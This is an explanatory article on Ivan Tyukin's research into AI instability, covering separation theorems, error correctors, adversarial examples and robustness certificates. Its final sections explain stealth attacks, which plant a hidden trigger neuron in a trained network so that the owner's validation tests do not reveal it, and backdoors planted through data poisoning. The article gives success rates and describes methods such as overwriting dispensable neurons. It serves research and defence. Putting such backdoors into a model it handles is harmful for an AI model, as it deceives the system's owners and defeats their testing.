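# Ivan Tyukin on stealth attacks and the inevitability of AI instability

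## Who is Ivan Tyukin, and what geometry does his work rest on?

Ivan Tyukin is a mathematician at King's College London who studies errors and instability in artificial intelligence. A system is unstable when a tiny change to its input or to the system itself produces a wrong answer. Tyukin proves theorems about when such failures must occur and when a small addition to a trained system can repair them. His collaborators on this work include Alexander Gorban, his long-standing co-author at the University of Leicester, as well as Desmond Higham, Alexander Bastounis, Oliver Sutton and Qinghua Zhou. The work on repair came first, and it rests on the fact that in a space with many dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate a single random point from millions of others.

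Tyukin received his doctorate in 2001, worked at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Japan and joined Leicester in 2007, where he became a professor in 2018. The University of Leicester's profile, *Professor Ivan Tyukin*, lists among his long-term interests adaptive control, which studies systems that adjust their own settings as they run. King's College London's staff page, *Ivan Tyukin*, says he has been Professor of Mathematical Data Science and Modelling there since February 2022. He brought a Turing AI Fellowship with him. The public funder UKRI's grant record, *Turing AI Fellowship*, gives its end date as 31 December 2025 and its aim as a theory of AI systems that are robust, resilient and able to learn while in use, with provable guarantees.

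### Feature vectors and flat boundaries

A typical classifier first turns an input, such as an image, into a list of n numbers called a feature vector, then uses that list to assign a label. The space of all these lists is the latent space. A linear separator is a flat boundary in this space, defined by a weight vector and a threshold. A single artificial neuron computes which side of the boundary a feature vector is on by multiplying each coordinate by its weight, adding the products, and checking whether the total exceeds the threshold.

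In high dimension, a linear separator can usually put one feature vector x on one side and all the other vectors in a large set on the other. This is usually impossible in two dimensions, where a point in the middle of the set has neighbours in every direction. Finding the separator takes no search, because x itself can serve as the weight vector and its squared length, (x, x), as the threshold. Another point y then falls on the wrong side only if the inner product (x, y) is larger than (x, x).

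Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, interpret that inequality geometrically, since it holds exactly when x lies inside the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to y. If y lies in the n-dimensional ball of radius 1, this smaller ball has radius ‖y‖/2, where ‖y‖ is the length of y. Volume grows with the n-th power of the radius, so if x is chosen uniformly at random from the unit ball, it lands in the smaller ball with probability (‖y‖/2)ⁿ. If y is also chosen uniformly at random, ‖y‖ⁿ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its average is one half in any dimension. The test therefore fails for a random pair with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

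In the plane that is one chance in eight. In 50 dimensions it is 1/2⁵¹, less than one in two thousand trillion. Three million points form about nine trillion ordered pairs (cutting x off from y and cutting y off from x are different tests), and nine trillion divided by 2⁵¹ is about 0.004. Adding up the probabilities can only overstate the risk, and it does not require the pairs to be independent. So with probability of at least 99.6%, every one of the three million points has a separator that cuts it off from all the others. In ten dimensions, the same sum gives about five expected failures among only a hundred points. Every two extra dimensions double the number of points allowed at the same risk.

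Concentration of measure, the tendency of random points in high dimensions to cluster in a thin region, explains why this happens. Only a fraction 0.9ⁿ of the unit ball's volume lies within distance 0.9 of the centre. At n = 50 that is half of one per cent, so nearly all points lie close to the surface. Most also extend only a short way in any given direction. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin show this in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* for points on the surface, where the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. In 50 dimensions, x extends almost 1 from the centre in its own direction, while a typical other point extends only about 0.14 in that direction, so a cut just below x separates it from the others.

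In 1957, Richard Bellman wrote of a "curse of dimensionality", the trouble that many dimensions cause in optimisation, and the phrase spread to data analysis. Gorban and Tyukin write of a "blessing of dimensionality" because extra dimensions make it easier to separate one point from many others. David Donoho and Jared Tanner had already described in 2009, as a surprise, how readily a random point separates from a large random set. Gorban and Tyukin added that the simplest kind of separator is enough, and that a formula gives it in a single step. They call such results stochastic separation theorems, also the title of their 2017 paper, *Stochastic Separation Theorems*.

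Real feature vectors do not fill a ball evenly. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, ran the test on samples of 10,000 points from two other distributions. In ten dimensions, the test cut off about 27% of points uniform in a cube and 16% of points from a Gaussian. In 30 dimensions, the shares were 99.9% and 98%.

### Correctors: repair without retraining

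Retraining a deployed system to fix a mistake is expensive and may introduce new errors. A corrector leaves the system as it is and adds a small unit that reads its feature vectors. A separator in the unit puts the known error on one side and the recorded cases of correct behaviour on the other. The unit does nothing on the recorded cases, but when the error or a very similar input comes up, it replaces the system's answer with one from a substitute rule. An owner can stack correctors, treating the repaired system as the next one to repair.

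Gorban and Tyukin's group tried this on a pedestrian detector. They trained VGG-11, a standard image-recognition network, on 114,000 images with pedestrians and 375,000 without, and took feature vectors of 4,096 numbers from one of its last layers. Their correctors were meant only to cancel false alarms. The plain test, which used the error's own vector as the weights, cancelled each chosen false alarm but also rejected about 2% of the 114,000 real pedestrians, on average over 25 trials. This happened because the data varied a lot along a few directions and very little along most.

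So they kept the 50 directions in which the data varied most and rescaled the data to have equal spread along each, a step called whitening. Each of 25 correctors then cancelled its own error without losing any of the 114,000 pedestrians. A single unit failed to cancel all 25 errors together with 50 directions, but succeeded, again without loss, once they kept more than 87.

Results on video footage were more mixed. On street scenes from Nottingham, a whitened corrector removed single false alarms cleanly, but it rejected more real pedestrians as it had to cover more errors. A support vector machine, which the researchers trained iteratively, removed 13 errors without losing any correct detections. On a test video from the French institute INRIA, a corrector of this type cut false alarms from 31 to 0 and lost one of 490 correct detections. On footage from ETH Zurich, it removed all nine false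 alarms but lost 118 of 4,288 correct detections, which is a poor trade for a system meant to detect people. The researchers trained a new corrector for each video, so these counts measure how well correctors fix known errors more than how well they prevent new ones.

Later papers extend the method. In *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2018), Tyukin, Gorban and co-authors replace the single unit with small groups and cascades of linear classifiers, which can handle systematic errors as well as isolated ones. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) acknowledges that correctors may conflict if a system makes too many mistakes. A 2023 article by Gorban and others in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, "Stochastic Separation Theorems: How Geometry May Help to Correct AI Errors", brought the subject to a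 broader mathematical audience. UKRI lists it among the fellowship's publications.

*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024) presents correctors that moderate an AI system's decisions after training on a modest amount of labelled data. The paper seeks bounds on their performance in the most general setting. Existing results required the user to know in advance how probable errors were, how much loss they would cause, or both.

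### Learning a class from a few examples

A corrector memorises an error. A system that learns a new class from a few examples (a few-shot learner) or from a single one (a one-shot learner) must also recognise members of the class that it has never seen. Classical learning theory is of little help here because its guarantees are normally meaningful only for large samples, yet such systems do work in practice.

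*Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2021) proposes two conditions on the latent space that would explain this success. First, the feature vectors of the data the system already handles lie in the unit ball, and their density never exceeds C·rⁿ times the uniform density, for some constants C and r. Second, the new class is compact, meaning that its feature vectors lie in a ball of radius v and their density there has a similar upper bound.

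The learning rule is then almost the same as a corrector. It averages the feature vectors of the k examples, uses the direction of that average as the weight vector, sets a threshold θ, and gives the new label to everything beyond it. The share of old inputs whose answer changes is at most (C/2)·[r√(1−θ²)]ⁿ. If C = r = 1 and θ = 1/2, this bound is 24% in 5 dimensions and below 0.04% in 50.

Recognising new members of a class depends on how accurately the average of the examples locates the class's centre. In high dimension, the examples deviate from the centre in nearly perpendicular directions, so averaging shrinks the deviations, and the average of k examples typically lies about v/√k from the centre, where v is the class's radius. The theorem requires the average to be further from the origin than this distance, plus a small allowance for deviations that are not quite perpendicular. With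 one example, the class's radius must be smaller than the example's distance from the origin. With four, the typical error falls to about half the radius, so the class can be broader. If these conditions hold and the crowding is mild enough, the chance of labelling a new member correctly approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

Tyukin and colleagues note that their rule closely resembles matching networks and prototypical networks, two methods that practitioners had already found to work. But the paper is purely theoretical, and they do not test whether any particular trained network meets the two conditions. They suggest writing these conditions into the training objective. They also warn that learning a class with no compact representation may take exponentially many examples.

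### When data cluster or lie in few dimensions

Feature vectors with thousands of coordinates may still vary in only a few ways. The pedestrian detector's data has 4,096 dimensions, but two standard rules for counting the directions that matter gave 13 and 45. If the data behaved like uniform points in 13 dimensions, a random error would be expected to fail the basic test against about seven of the 114,000 pedestrians. In 45 dimensions, the expected number of failures would be below two billionths.

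Gorban and colleagues therefore propose to measure the dimension of data by how separable its points are. Their method is to find how often pairs of points fail the separability test, and then find the dimension in which points distributed uniformly in a ball would fail equally often. This intrinsic dimension can be far lower than the number of coordinates. For mixed data, they suggest extracting the low-dimensional structure first and applying separation to the remainder.

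Clustering can make separation less likely. The ball that causes trouble around y always has a small volume, but it can hold many points if the data crowd into small regions. The 2018 paper therefore limits density, much as the few-shot theorem does. If the density of a new point never exceeds C·rⁿ times the uniform one, with r below 2, the point separates from any fixed set of old points in the unit ball up to a certain size. Moderate clustering is enough to remove most of the blessing of dimensionality. At C = 1, n = 50 and a 1% risk of failure, that size falls from about eleven trillion for r = 1 to about 700 for r = 1.6.

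In this theorem, the old points can be arbitrary, and only the new one has to be random. This answers a second worry, that data from a working system are rarely independent draws from one fixed distribution. The authors thank Geoffrey Hinton for that remark.

Gorban and colleagues' reply to clustering is weaker than it first appears. They prove that if points in any arrangement, however clustered, are each shifted to a random position within a distance ε, the shifted points are separable with high probability. This holds even for sets whose size grows exponentially with dimension, but the growth rate depends on ε. For ε = 0.1, the size can grow by a factor of at most about 1.0011 per dimension, so even in 4,096 dimensions the theorem covers fewer than a hundred points. Real data may separate much better than the theorem guarantees, as it did with the pedestrian detector.

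Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin studied the size of these guarantees in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020), where they also acknowledge that anyone able to correct a system this way could attack it the same way. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021) presents theorems for data with many small clusters and combines elementary correctors into multi-correctors. It also offers an alternative foundation that replaces probability with functional analysis and lets the dimension go to infinity.

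## Why can an accurate classifier fail on tiny changes, and can testing rule this out?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model change its answer. The survey by Bastounis and colleagues opens with a photograph of a peacock, which the image classifier SqueezeNet labels correctly. Different changes, each too small to see, cause the network to label the photograph a scorpion, a Rottweiler or a toaster. Experiments suggest that almost any image is vulnerable to such an attack, in every network of this general type.

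An accurate classifier can fail on tiny changes partly because those changes add up across many inputs. Suppose an attacker shifts each of the n numbers fed to a linear classifier by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The weighted total then changes by n × ε × the average size of a weight. A standard image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so shifts that are individually invisible can add up to a large change in the total. Neural networks are not linear, but a smooth network is almost linear over short distances. An attacker with access to the network can also compute the most damaging direction with little computation, using the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input number).

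This explains how attacks work, but not why an accurate classifier should have its boundary so close to the data.

### High dimension puts most points near the boundary

The survey gives an example in which points lie at random on the surface of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Points in the northern hemisphere belong to class A and those in the southern to class B, so the correct rule is to check the sign of the first coordinate. The square of each coordinate averages 1/n. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches t times its average with probability at most 1/t.

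In dimension 10,000, the average squared distance from the plane of the equator is 0.0001. A point at least 0.1 from the plane has a squared distance of at least 0.01, a hundred times the average, so at most 1% of points can be that far away. At least 99% of points therefore lie within 0.1 of the plane, which is the true boundary, although two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. A short push can move nearly any of them across. Better training cannot help, because the classifier in this example is already the correct rule.

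A point pushed over the equator belongs to the other class, unlike the altered peacock, which is still a peacock. The hemispheres example shows that an accurate classifier can have almost all the data close to its boundary, but further assumptions are needed to show that this leads to errors.

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, state conditions under which adversarial examples are almost unavoidable for a general classifier. They consider a ball of radius r in the classifier's input or latent space and make three assumptions:

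- A share ν of class A falls in a region inside the ball where the classifier answers A.
- Within a distance Δ of every point on the ball's surface, there is a point to which the classifier gives another label.
- The density of class A inside the ball is at most C times the uniform density.

When n is large, nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to its surface, so most of the class must lie in an outer shell of thickness ε. From any point in the shell, a change of at most ε reaches the surface, and a further Δ reaches another label. The probability that a random input belongs to class A and has an adversarial example within ε + Δ is therefore at least P(A)·[ν − C(1 − ε/r)ⁿ], where P(A) is the share of all inputs in the class and (1 − ε/r)ⁿ is the share of the ball's volume enclosed by the shell. If ν = C = 1 and the shell's thickness is 5% of the radius, at least 40% of the class has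 such adversarial examples in 10 dimensions, and at least 99.4% does in 100 dimensions.

Shafahi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 using a bound on the density of the whole distribution, whereas Tyukin and colleagues need the bound only inside one ball. Their guarantee disappears if n is small, or if the data crowd together so tightly that C grows as fast as the volume shrinks. It also matters only where Δ is small, which depends on where the particular classifier's boundary lies.

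### Random noise rarely points in the dangerous direction

An owner might try to find such weaknesses by adding random noise to test images and checking whether the answers change. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains why this usually fails. Suppose an n-dimensional input lies at distance ε from a flat boundary. Only the part of a change that points straight towards the boundary brings the input closer to it, and a random change of length L typically moves the input only about L/√n towards or away from the boundary.

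They prove that a random change drawn from a ball of radius kε crosses the boundary with probability at most ½(1 − 1/k²)^(n/2). For k = 10 and n = 3,072 (the number of colour values in a 32-by-32-pixel image), the bound is about 10⁻⁷.

In a simple model, a classifier can be accurate and seem stable yet still be vulnerable to tiny changes. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions. The centres are 0.1 apart, and the classifier's boundary lies halfway between them. The balls overlap almost entirely, yet at most about two points in a million fall on the wrong side of the boundary. For all but about two points in a million, an adversarial change of length 0.1 can cause misclassification. After a random change of that length, a random point is misclassified at most about three times in 100,000. Attacks are also nearly universal, since a change that pushes one point far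 enough across the boundary will probably push others of its class across it too.

To compare this with real networks, Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, into pairs of classes and trained a network on each pair. The figures here are medians over nine pairs, for test images. The networks were 95.80% accurate, and the researchers could attack 89.96% of the correctly classified images. They applied 2,000 random changes to each attackable image. Changes of up to 5 times the attack's size flipped the classification of 2.57% of these images at least once. At up to 10 times the attack's size, the share was 40.57%, although it ranged from about 6% for some pairs to 45% for others.

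The second figure is far above what the flat-boundary formula allows. At a chance of 10⁻⁷ per change, 2,000 changes should flip at most about 0.02% of images. At 5 times the attack's size, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ per change, so no flips would be expected. Real boundaries must therefore break the model's assumptions. They may lie closer than the attack suggests, since the researchers searched only along the gradient and the size of the attack is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. For one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 largest random changes succeeded. A flat boundary could produce that rate only if it lay at no more than about 0.4 times the distance the attack measured. Alternatively, the boundary may bend towards the image, or the large changes may reach a different part of the boundary. The measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

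So the formula predicts rates on CIFAR-10 poorly, but the asymmetry it describes is real. About 96% of the drastic random changes left the cat's label unchanged, while a deliberate change a tenth the size altered it. The asymmetry is stronger on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On two standard networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, the researchers could attack 94.2% and 97.07% of the correctly classified images. Random noise up to 10 times the attack's size changed the labels of only 2.5% and 1.4% of those vulnerable images, and smaller noise changed virtually none. Sutton and colleagues suggest that these rates are lower than on CIFAR-10 because the images have a higher dimension.

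Surprisingly, a gap between the classes makes the problem harder to detect. The hemisphere example has no gap, and a typical point lies about 1/√n from the boundary. Noise of length 0.1 moves the point toward or away from the boundary by about a tenth of that distance, so about 3% of points flip in any high dimension, and a modest noise test would reveal the weakness. Sutton and colleagues prove that the same holds for two half-balls touching along their flat faces. Once a fixed gap separates the half-balls, the chance of a flip falls exponentially with n. The typical input is then stable against very small changes, but testing with noise gives almost no warning that slightly larger changes can flip it.

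Training with noise does not help much either. With the heaviest noise tested, accuracy at telling birds from cats fell from 85.2% to 76.4%, and the share of correctly classified images vulnerable to attack rose slightly, from 90.0% to 92.4%. For ships and trucks, that share fell from 78% to 62%, but accuracy also fell, by 21 percentage points.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that stress-testing a system with purely random changes is not enough. Sutton and colleagues go further and argue that defences based on noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with dimension. This is true of methods that depend on a random change flipping the answer, but it is less convincing against randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier with a majority vote of its answers on noisy copies of the input. Smoothing uses how often those answers agree to prove that the vote is stable, so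 it doesn't need to find the rare change that flips the answer.

### Two networks with the same loss

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, construct data for which nothing in training favours stable networks over unstable ones.

In one example, a cube in n dimensions has its corners on a sphere of radius 1. Half the data belong to class 1 and lie at the corners, with all 2ⁿ corners equally likely. The other half belong to class 0 and lie on the sphere, outside a slightly larger cube, so a gap always separates the classes.

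A network with 2n neurons in its first layer, one for each face of the cube, can output 1 inside the cube and on its surface, and 0 everywhere else. It makes no errors on the training data or on any test data from the same distribution. But every point of class 1 lies on the cube's surface. A small random change keeps such a point inside the cube only if it moves the point inwards along all n coordinates, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. In 30 dimensions that is less than one in a billion, so almost every tiny random change produces an error.

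This affects nearly half of all the data. Of 10,000 training and test points, at least 4,800 are unstable with probability above 0.9996.

A stable network for the same data uses a slightly larger cube, whose surface runs through the gap. The two networks have the same architecture and weights and differ only in their thresholds. Multiplying all the weights and thresholds in the first layer by a small constant leaves both networks' answers unchanged, so the difference between their thresholds can be made arbitrarily small.

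Training minimises a loss, here the sum of the penalties for wrong answers at the data points. Both networks answer every point correctly, so both have a loss of exactly zero. The loss does not depend on where the boundary runs between the points. The usual remedy of penalising large weights does not help, because the unstable network gives the same answers however small its weights become. Limiting how steeply the output can change before the final step also fails, because the last neuron turns any difference, however slight, into a yes or a no.

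The theorem shows that an unstable network exists among the zero-loss solutions, but not whether training would ever reach it. One random change to a corner point would also almost certainly expose this instability, whereas noise seldom reveals the weakness of the CIFAR-10 networks.

The survey also covers a stricter result by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić. For certain data with well-separated classes, every accurate network of a given size must be unstable, although a larger network can be both accurate and stable. The instability there comes from the network's size, whereas in the cube example stable and unstable networks have the same size.

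### What a robustness certificate leaves open

A robustness certificate proves that no change up to a stated size alters the model's answer at a particular input. The stable network in the cube example has a certificate at every point of its data, however many points there are. If the class 1 data moved to the corners of its own, larger cube, this network would fail just as the unstable one did.

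The case is more troubling when only k of the 2ⁿ corners have moved. Each new input then lands on an unstable point with probability k/2ⁿ⁺¹. With 30 dimensions and 1,000 moved corners, an owner who certifies the network on 10,000 randomly drawn points has a 99.5% chance of drawing no unstable ones. The chance that at least one of the next million inputs lands on an unstable point is about 37%. Bastounis and colleagues relate this to "dark data", data that matter but that nobody has collected, and conclude that minimising the risk requires data sets exponentially large in n. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, *The inevitability and typicality of instabilities and fragility in AI*, Tyukin likewise warns that even perfectly stable models may have undetected fragility.

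Certificates on known data are still useful. If 10,000 independently drawn inputs all receive one, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of inputs from the same source would be unstable under changes of the certified size. That may be enough for a photo album but not for a braking system. The bound also doesn't apply to inputs from a different source.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

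None of the twelve rigorous results in the survey's table covers every classifier on every data set. Six apply to arbitrary classifiers but assume that the inputs under attack are drawn at random from some distribution. The results that allow arbitrary inputs restrict the classifier, for example to a linear or nearly linear one.

Photographs are spread very unevenly through the space of possible images, most of which look like static. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) centre their objection on this in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They point out that people recognise images quite robustly, so a robust classifier for natural images exists, and they ask what this implies about the data.

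Their first theorem is that if a classifier is robust to changes of length ε on all but a small share of inputs, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set of exponentially small volume (at most a constant times e^(−nε) in n dimensions). This is because the robust points of a class must lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to it, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region leaves almost no volume.

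Concentration in a small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could overlap there. Pal and colleagues prove a converse under a stronger condition. If each class is concentrated on its own small set and seldom comes within 2ε of another class's set, a robust classifier exists. Their example uses the same sphere as the survey. Class 1 fills a small cap, and its density rises so steeply towards the cap's centre that a point's distance from the centre is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.1. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut along the edge of the cap is robust for most points in any dimension, because only class 1 points near the edge are at risk and almost no class 2 points lie close to it.

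This does not contradict Tyukin and colleagues, whose conditions exclude such crowding. The dispute becomes whether real data are crowded enough, which no one can settle from the number of pixels alone. Low dimension does not remove the danger by itself. If photographs vary in only a few hundred ways, a robust classifier may exist, but ordinary training does little to control how a network responds to changes in all the other directions. Pal and colleagues stress that their general theorem does not show how to find the robust classifier. They do construct one for data near a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces, and on images of handwritten digits it is certifiably robust to some changes for which randomised smoothing gives no certificate.

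Adversarial training is the main practical attempt to find such a classifier. It generates attacks during training and penalises the network for failing on them, so it uses the neighbourhood of each data point as well as the loss at the point itself. The argument from equal losses therefore does not apply. Bastounis and colleagues accept adversarial training as a possible remedy, but note that checking every point in each neighbourhood may be overwhelming when n is large.

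Adversarial training works in part. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% when a standard set of attacks could shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Average accuracy under attack was 53.44% for CIFAR-10 models and 46.69% for ImageNet models, where the permitted shift was half as large. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by an average of about eight percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same or similar design. None of the theorems above proves that the best model must fail on the quarter of images it still gets wrong under attack. Proving that would require checking that the CIFAR-10 data meet the theorems' conditions.

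A classifier that resists small changes can still draw category boundaries in different places than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four leading robust ImageNet classifiers, which scored between 42% and 62% under attack, and generated 1,008 images on which pairs of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two labels for the images. Each classifier matched their choices about half the time, but the average had to be near half because two models that disagree cannot both match a person's choice. Seventeen other robust models provide a fairer test because they had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

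### The resilience duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those in healthcare or law enforcement, to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Bastounis and colleagues advise that "generically-worded, unquantified" regulations on AI reliability must acknowledge inevitability results. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology*, a 2025 opinion piece, says that the Act has set an "impossibly high bar" if "resilient" is taken literally.

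That criticism is fair if resilience means that no input has an adversarial example, but weaker if it means meeting a numerical standard. The best CIFAR-10 model already meets a standard of 75% accuracy under small shifts, and a regulator could require more or less depending on how much harm a failure would do. The Act allows this because it calls for technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. But it does not state how large a change a system must withstand, or on what share of inputs.

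There is some time to settle those figures, because an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

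## How can a model be altered without its owner noticing?

A stealth attack alters the model itself, whereas an adversarial example alters only the input. The altered model gives the attacker's chosen answer to one input, the trigger, and behaves as before on everything the owner tests. Tyukin and colleagues introduced the idea in their 2020 paper. The attacker could be a disgruntled developer, a company that trains models for clients, or someone who alters a public model and shares it again.

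In the formal definition, the owner keeps a secret validation set of at most M inputs, along with the original model's outputs on them, and checks that the model still reproduces those outputs. The attacker knows M but not the inputs. The attack succeeds if no output on the validation set changes by more than a tolerance ε, while the output on the trigger changes by at least a required amount Δ. The definition measures only how much the outputs change, regardless of whether they were correct before or after the attack.

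An attacker who knew the validation set and could change many weights could easily alter the model unnoticed, because a large enough network can be retrained to reproduce all the recorded answers and also give one false answer. Tyukin and colleagues study the harder case, in which the attacker cannot see the validation set and changes only one neuron.

Data poisoning can also plant a trigger, but it corrupts the training data and so requires a training run, which a stealth attack does not. Poisoning usually counts as a success if the model's accuracy stays within a margin the owner accepts, whereas a stealth attack can leave every validation output unchanged.

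The two routes also differ in what a defender can recover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers rule-based triggers that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Kaneko proves that a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct such a rule by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. The proof does not cover rules written directly into the weights.

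### One neuron that stays silent

The attack is a corrector used for harm. The attacker builds its one neuron from the feature vector of the trigger instead of that of a known error, and sets the neuron's threshold just below the total that the trigger produces. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of artificial neuron, outputs exactly zero below its threshold. If every validation input falls below the threshold, the neuron adds nothing to any answer the owner checks, and ε is zero. The neuron fires on the trigger, and the attacker can make its output strong enough to impose any label.

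The attack fails if a validation input also crosses the threshold. Suppose all feature vectors lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and the attacker draws the trigger's vector uniformly from that ball. The argument for why correctors work then applies here too. As the threshold moves closer to the trigger, the chance that a given validation input crosses it falls to at most 2⁻ⁿ. With M validation inputs, the attack therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − M·2⁻ⁿ.

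With 10,000 validation inputs, this bound guarantees nothing in 10 dimensions. In 20 dimensions it guarantees that the attack succeeds with at least 99% probability, and in 50 the chance of failure is below one in a hundred billion. The bound holds wherever the validation vectors lie in the ball, so choosing test images more carefully doesn't help the owner unless the choice depends on the trigger. The owner would need about 2ⁿ inputs in n dimensions to defeat the guarantee by testing alone.

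### When the trigger misses its mark

The 2020 theorem assumes that the attacker can find an input with exactly the feature vector drawn. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2024) allows the input's feature vector to differ from the one drawn. In that paper, the attacker can also start from a chosen target image and look for a trigger whose feature vector lies a set distance from the target's, in a random direction, so that the trigger can pass for ordinary data.

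They calculated two guarantees for 200 dimensions and 2,500 validation inputs. The miss is a share of the intended distance between trigger and target.

| Miss | Guaranteed success, any validation data in the ball | Guaranteed success, with a further assumption on the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | none | 0.886 |
| 0.15 | none | 0.533 |
| 0.20 | none | 0.148 |

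The first guarantee breaks down quickly because it assumes the worst case, in which the miss tilts the neuron towards a validation point. With a perfect match, a validation vector can activate the neuron only if the cosine of the angle between that vector and the trigger's direction is at least 0.3. For two random directions in 200 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.07. A miss of 0.10 lowers the threshold to about 0.17, and the theorem then allows for about 18 expected crossings among the 2,500 inputs.

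The result also assumes that the validation vectors are random and not too crowded. They must lie in a ball of half the radius, and no smaller ball may hold more than 100 times the share of them that it would hold if they were spread evenly. The attacker chooses the trigger without knowing these points, so the trigger's error in reaching its target does not depend on where they lie. Most of the attacker's remaining risk is that the drawn direction points from the target into the bulk of the data. That risk hardly depends on M, so a larger validation set gives the owner little extra protection.

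The 2021 paper also shows that high dimension is not strictly necessary. If the trigger lies at the edge of the ball and the match is good enough, a flat cut can slice off a cap so thin that it almost certainly contains no validation point. This requires a neuron with enormous weights. In two dimensions, keeping the risk of failure to 1% with 2,500 validation inputs would take weights about a billion times larger than those needed for the 10% safety margin used in the experiments. An owner who looked at the weights would almost certainly notice them.

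### Attacks on two image networks

The researchers first attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 that labelled 87.56% of test images correctly. They added one neuron, which took 128 features as input, and used 1,000 images as the hidden validation set. Of 20 attacks, 13 succeeded. In the other seven, at least one validation image activated the neuron. This test is strict because a small response need not change a label, so an owner who checked only labels might not have noticed some of the failed attacks either. With only 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

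The second network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and used 200 features. All 20 attacks that added a neuron succeeded with 2,475 validation images. But adding a neuron changes the network's structure, which an owner could discover by counting neurons. The researchers also tried overwriting an existing neuron to avoid this, and 17 of 20 of those attacks succeeded.

The original digit network gave 14 of the 20 triggers the same label as their target images, so most of these triggers needed the altered neuron to work and were not ordinary adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 triggers looked very similar to their targets, but the digit triggers looked noticeably different.

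Overwriting works because large networks contain neurons that contribute almost nothing. In the CIFAR-10 network, the attacked layer had 128 neurons, and the researchers could remove any one of 85 of them without changing any validation answers. Removing any one of the others changed fewer than 3% of the answers. They then trained 100 networks to recognize digits at each of five layer widths. Removing the neuron they ranked as most dispensable changed nothing in over 90% of the networks with 400-neuron layers and over 60% of those with ten-neuron layers.

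Lower dimension made the attacks harder, as the theory predicts. When the researchers cut the digit network's usable dimensions from 109–128 to 32–39, successes fell to 10 of 20 with an added neuron and 8 of 20 with an overwritten one. When they doubled the distance between trigger and target, the counts returned to 20 and 17. The formula explains this large effect, since doubling the distance raises its guarantee from zero to about 86% for a perfect match in 35 dimensions.

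### In what sense is the attack inevitable?

According to the theorems, if a model meets certain conditions, a random draw will almost always produce a working attack, whatever the model's task and however its owner trained it. A fixed set of tests will inevitably fail to reveal the change the attack makes to the model. The theorems do not imply that models will go wrong by themselves or that someone will attack them.

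The attacker needs write access to the model, and anyone with that access could do cruder damage. The attacker must also know a bound on the spread of the feature vectors. This requirement is mild because any valid bound will do, and in the experiments the researchers estimated one from 1% of the available images.

Reachability is more demanding. Every position the attacker might draw must be close to the feature vector of some real input. Tyukin and colleagues assume that the attacker can always find such an input and leave open how hard this is in general. In the CIFAR-10 network, an average image activated only about nine of the 128 features, so most of the space was hard to reach. The 2020 bound gives no guarantee in nine dimensions with 1,000 validation images.

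The attacks succeeded well beyond what the theorems guarantee. In the digit experiments with an added neuron, the triggers missed their intended positions by between 18% and 44%. For the first of these attacks, the basic guarantee would have been below zero even if the trigger had matched its intended position exactly. The practical threat therefore looks more serious than the bounds suggest, but the evidence for this rests on experiments with two small networks with ten classes each. The researchers treated pixel values as real numbers, whereas image files normally store whole numbers, and they did not test how rounding would affect the attacks.

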